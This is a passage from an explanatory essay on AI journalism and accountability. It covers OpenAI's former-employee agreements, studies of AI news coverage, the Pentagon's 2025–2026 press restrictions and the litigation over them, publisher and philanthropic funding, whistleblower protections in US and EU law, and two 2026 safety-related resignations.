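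Within about a week of the first story, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released most of them from the promise not to criticise the company. In June, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking the industry to drop such promises where they covered risks. In July, Anthropic admitted that some of its own severance agreements had contained similar terms and said it would not enforce them. Whistleblowers also complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements discouraged staff from reporting to regulators.

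This was easier to prove than the Lavender story, because Piper had the contracts and OpenAI could not dispute their wording. The results also came much faster. The most important effect for the public was probably learning that former employees' silence might not mean they had little to complain about, as someone might reasonably have assumed before the story.

Even after the change, former employees must keep their companies' technical details confidential, so they can say they think a safety test was inadequate but may not be able to describe the test.

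### What AI news covers

Most AI news involves no leaked documents. In 2018 Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen of the Reuters Institute at Oxford studied 760 articles published by six British news outlets over eight months. Nearly 60% concerned a company's product, announcement or initiative. A third of the sources cited in the articles came from industry, almost twice the share from universities, and 12% of the articles mentioned Elon Musk. Ching-Hua Chuan and colleagues examined 399 articles published in five large American newspapers between 2009 and 2018 and found that they discussed AI's benefits more often than its risks.

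Both studies are out of date, since they ended years before ChatGPT. In 2025 Mowafak Allaham, Kimon Kieslich and Nicholas Diakopoulos compared coverage of AI risks in six countries, including the United States, India and Israel. They found that news media in different countries emphasised different risks, as did left-leaning and right-leaning outlets in the United States. Someone who follows AI through one outlet may therefore get a partial idea of what could go wrong. The study covered only risks, so it doesn't update the British figures on how much AI news begins with a company announcement.

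When a company's announcement prompts an article, the company has chosen the subject, even if the reporter uses the launch to ask why it skipped a test. A launch also gives reporters a date, a spokesperson and a product to try. A secret military system offers none of these, so military AI is likely to receive less coverage than its importance deserves, though the older studies can't show how much it gets today. A useful new study would take every AI story from a dozen outlets over six months and record what prompted it, whom the reporter quoted and whether it concerned military use. Repeating the study each year would show whether coverage was improving.

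### The Pentagon's press rules

For decades, reporters with a Pentagon pass could walk between its press offices and talk to officials they met on the way. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *The New York Times Company v. Department of Defense* (2026) describes how this changed. In October 2025 the department announced that it could treat journalists as security risks, and take away their passes, if they solicited information it had not authorised for release, including unclassified information. One of the department's examples of solicitation was a social media post asking its staff for such material.

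Only one of the 56 outlets in the Pentagon Press Association agreed to sign an acknowledgment of the policy (Singh, 2026, *US appeals court keeps in place Pentagon’s escort policy for journalists*). Reporters from *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal* and Fox News were among those who gave up their passes. The department gave new passes to people such as the pro-Trump activist Laura Loomer and staff of Timcast Media, whose founder said the company was not an investigative news organisation.

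*The New York Times* sued, and the two sides have been in court ever since.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 March | Judge Paul Friedman rules key parts of the policy unconstitutional |
| 23 March | The Pentagon closes the reporters' workspace and requires an escort for every visit |
| 9 April | Friedman blocks the new restrictions |
| 27 April | An appeals court lets the escort rule stand for the time being |
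| 1 June | News breaks that the Pentagon has declared its press office a classified space |
| 30 June | Friedman blocks the escort rule in a second lawsuit, as probable retaliation |
| 16 July | The appeals court restores the escort rule and agrees to hear the case quickly |

In June, the Pentagon barred journalists from its press office, saying its speechwriters routinely handled classified information there (ABC News, *Pentagon bars journalists from press office, saying it's become a 'classified space'*, 2026).

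The government argues that the escort rule does little harm. It told the court that sixty reporters had attended media events since the rule began, and that nobody with a pass had missed a visit for lack of an escort. The rule applies to both friendly and critical outlets. In July the appeals judges thought the Pentagon would probably succeed in arguing that a rule applying to everyone was not severe enough to count as retaliation.

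The government's figures don't count the conversations that no longer happen. Julian Barnes, a *Times* reporter, testified that each conversation with press staff now needed its own appointment and escort, and that going to the Pentagon was rarely worthwhile. An official worried that targeting software keeps mistaking civilian lorries for military ones is unlikely to mention it in front of an escort. Informal contact had also helped the department by letting staff correct misunderstandings before publication, according to testimony from Chris Meagher, a former Pentagon press chief.

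The newspaper's output complicates its case. Courthouse News' *‘Orwellian’: New York Times asks judge to snipe Pentagon escort rule* gives figures from one of the newspaper's court filings. Between 31 October and 31 March, the newspaper published 308 stories about the Pentagon, including 109 scoops, compared with 170 stories and 60 scoops in an earlier period. Scoops made up 35% of the stories in both periods, while the share of stories using non-public information rose from 45% to 51%.

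Losing their passes did not stop *Times* reporters from getting secrets, though the war with Iran gave them more to write about. The figures are almost no help in judging the escort rule, which began only a week before the count ended. The newspaper's lawyer argued that its reporters already had deep relationships with their sources, and that escorts would make it much harder for newcomers to build any. If that is right, the damage will appear slowly, and first at small outlets. A specialist in military AI with no established sources in the building would probably find it hardest to replace the chance meetings there.

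### Who pays for AI reporting

Many publishers now earn money from the companies their reporters cover. OpenAI has paid to use articles from the Associated Press, the *Financial Times* and News Corp. The News Corp deal was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. Vox's owner announced a deal with OpenAI in May 2024, a week after Piper's second story. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to help Axios open local newsrooms in four cities, but Axios still published Mills's report on unreleased models.

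These cases show that a deal doesn't prevent critical reporting, but the public can't see when an editor has softened or dropped a story. *The New York Times* has a different conflict of interest, since it is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and would benefit if readers thought badly of the company. Publishers can at least disclose such interests beside each relevant story and keep the people who negotiate the deals away from the people who edit the news.

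Philanthropy pays for some of the reporting that advertising doesn't support. An investigation of a hidden model can take months and may produce nothing, so most editors can't afford many. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism helps pay early-career reporters in established newsrooms. Piper worked for Vox's Future Perfect, a section that began in 2018 with a Rockefeller Foundation grant.

The objection to foundation funding of AI journalism is that funders have opinions and investments. An article in Transformer calling for more openness about AI quoted Ajeya Cotra, who then worked at the foundation Open Philanthropy. The article disclosed that Open Philanthropy was Transformer's main funder. The foundation has long worried about catastrophic risks from AI, and critics fear that such money draws reporters towards imagined disasters and away from present harms, such as faulty welfare software.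 Dustin Moskovitz, who supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money, also invested early in Anthropic. Future Perfect has received money from a foundation whose founder was another early Anthropic investor.

Nobody has shown that either funder changed a story. Readers of Piper's story didn't need to trust the funder, because the contracts were genuine whoever paid for the reporting. Funding matters more for stories that rest on a reporter's judgement or on unnamed sources, and for the choice of what to investigate. A newsroom with several funders who disagree is less exposed to influence from any one of them.

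### What whistleblower laws cover

Transformer argues that protecting whistleblowers makes companies' statements more believable, because insiders are then more likely to expose a false one. California's SB 53 mainly protects a small group, employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The company may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of SB 53. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

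An engineer on a sales team who finds an alarming log is outside that group, and so are contractors. California's general labour law does protect employees who report lawbreaking to the government. SB 53 also wouldn't cover a safety employee who went to a newspaper. It probably wouldn't have helped the people who gave Vox the exit agreements, because unfair contracts are not a catastrophic risk and Vox is not an authority.

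The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would be broader. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect contractors as well as employees, and cover reports of security weaknesses and of failures to deal with substantial dangers to public safety, health or national security. Companies could not use a contract to make people give up these rights. But it too would protect only reports to regulators, Congress or the employer, not to the press. Congress had not passed it by the end of 2025. Unless it becomes law before the new Congress begins in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

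European law goes further. The EU's Whistleblower Directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, lets people go public if they reported to the authorities and nobody took appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. The first condition gives officials and companies a reason to respond to private reports. The directive leaves national rules on classified information in place, so it offers little protection to someone who works on a secret weapon.

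In the United States, federal employees may tell the public about serious wrongdoing if the information is not classified and no law forbids its release. They must report classified information through approved channels, such as an inspector general. Intelligence staff can take an urgent concern to the congressional intelligence committees, normally after going to their inspector general. An agency can end someone's career by withdrawing a security clearance, and courts have had little power to review the reasons since a 1988 Supreme Court decision.

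These restrictions exist because a single employee may misjudge what an enemy could learn from a document, and can't take it back after publication. But the Espionage Act doesn't let defendants argue that the public needed to know. In 2021 a judge sentenced Daniel Hale, a former Air Force intelligence analyst, to 45 months in prison for giving a reporter documents about American drone strikes. According to *The Intercept*, which published them, nearly 90% of the people killed in airstrikes during five months of one operation in Afghanistan were not the intended targets. A soldier with similar figures about AI targeting would face the same choice between reporting them confidentially and risking prison. Inspectors general could make the confidential route more useful to the public by publishing how many complaints about AI they receive each year and how many they uphold.

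### Two resignations in 2026

Insiders can also resign and say why. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to AI risk then surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Digital Market Reports wrote that by early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left his company and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

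Giving up a well-paid job is good evidence that a person is sincere, but weaker evidence that they are right. Coxon's warning was about the future of AI, which colleagues with the same access could disagree about, and people who stay because they are satisfied rarely make the news. Robinson's complaint was closer to something outsiders could check, because Robinson had worked on documents that the public relies on. But readers can't tell from the word "broken" which report to distrust, or whether the problem was a false result, a rushed test or a bad manager.

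Robinson's remark would have broken the agreement that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign in early 2024, so Piper's reporting may have made such criticism easier. Employees can also speak out without resigning. Mills quotes a public post from September in which Anthropic's alignment lead wrote that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. Employees who stay can keep watching the models, though they may be more careful about what they say.

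A former employee can help the public most by pointing to a specific sentence in a published safety report and explaining, without revealing secrets, why the evidence for it was weak. If confidentiality prevents even that, reporters and legislators who learn of the resignation still know whom to question. A congressional committee can subpoena a former employee, and a confidentiality agreement with a company is not normally a valid reason to refuse to answer.
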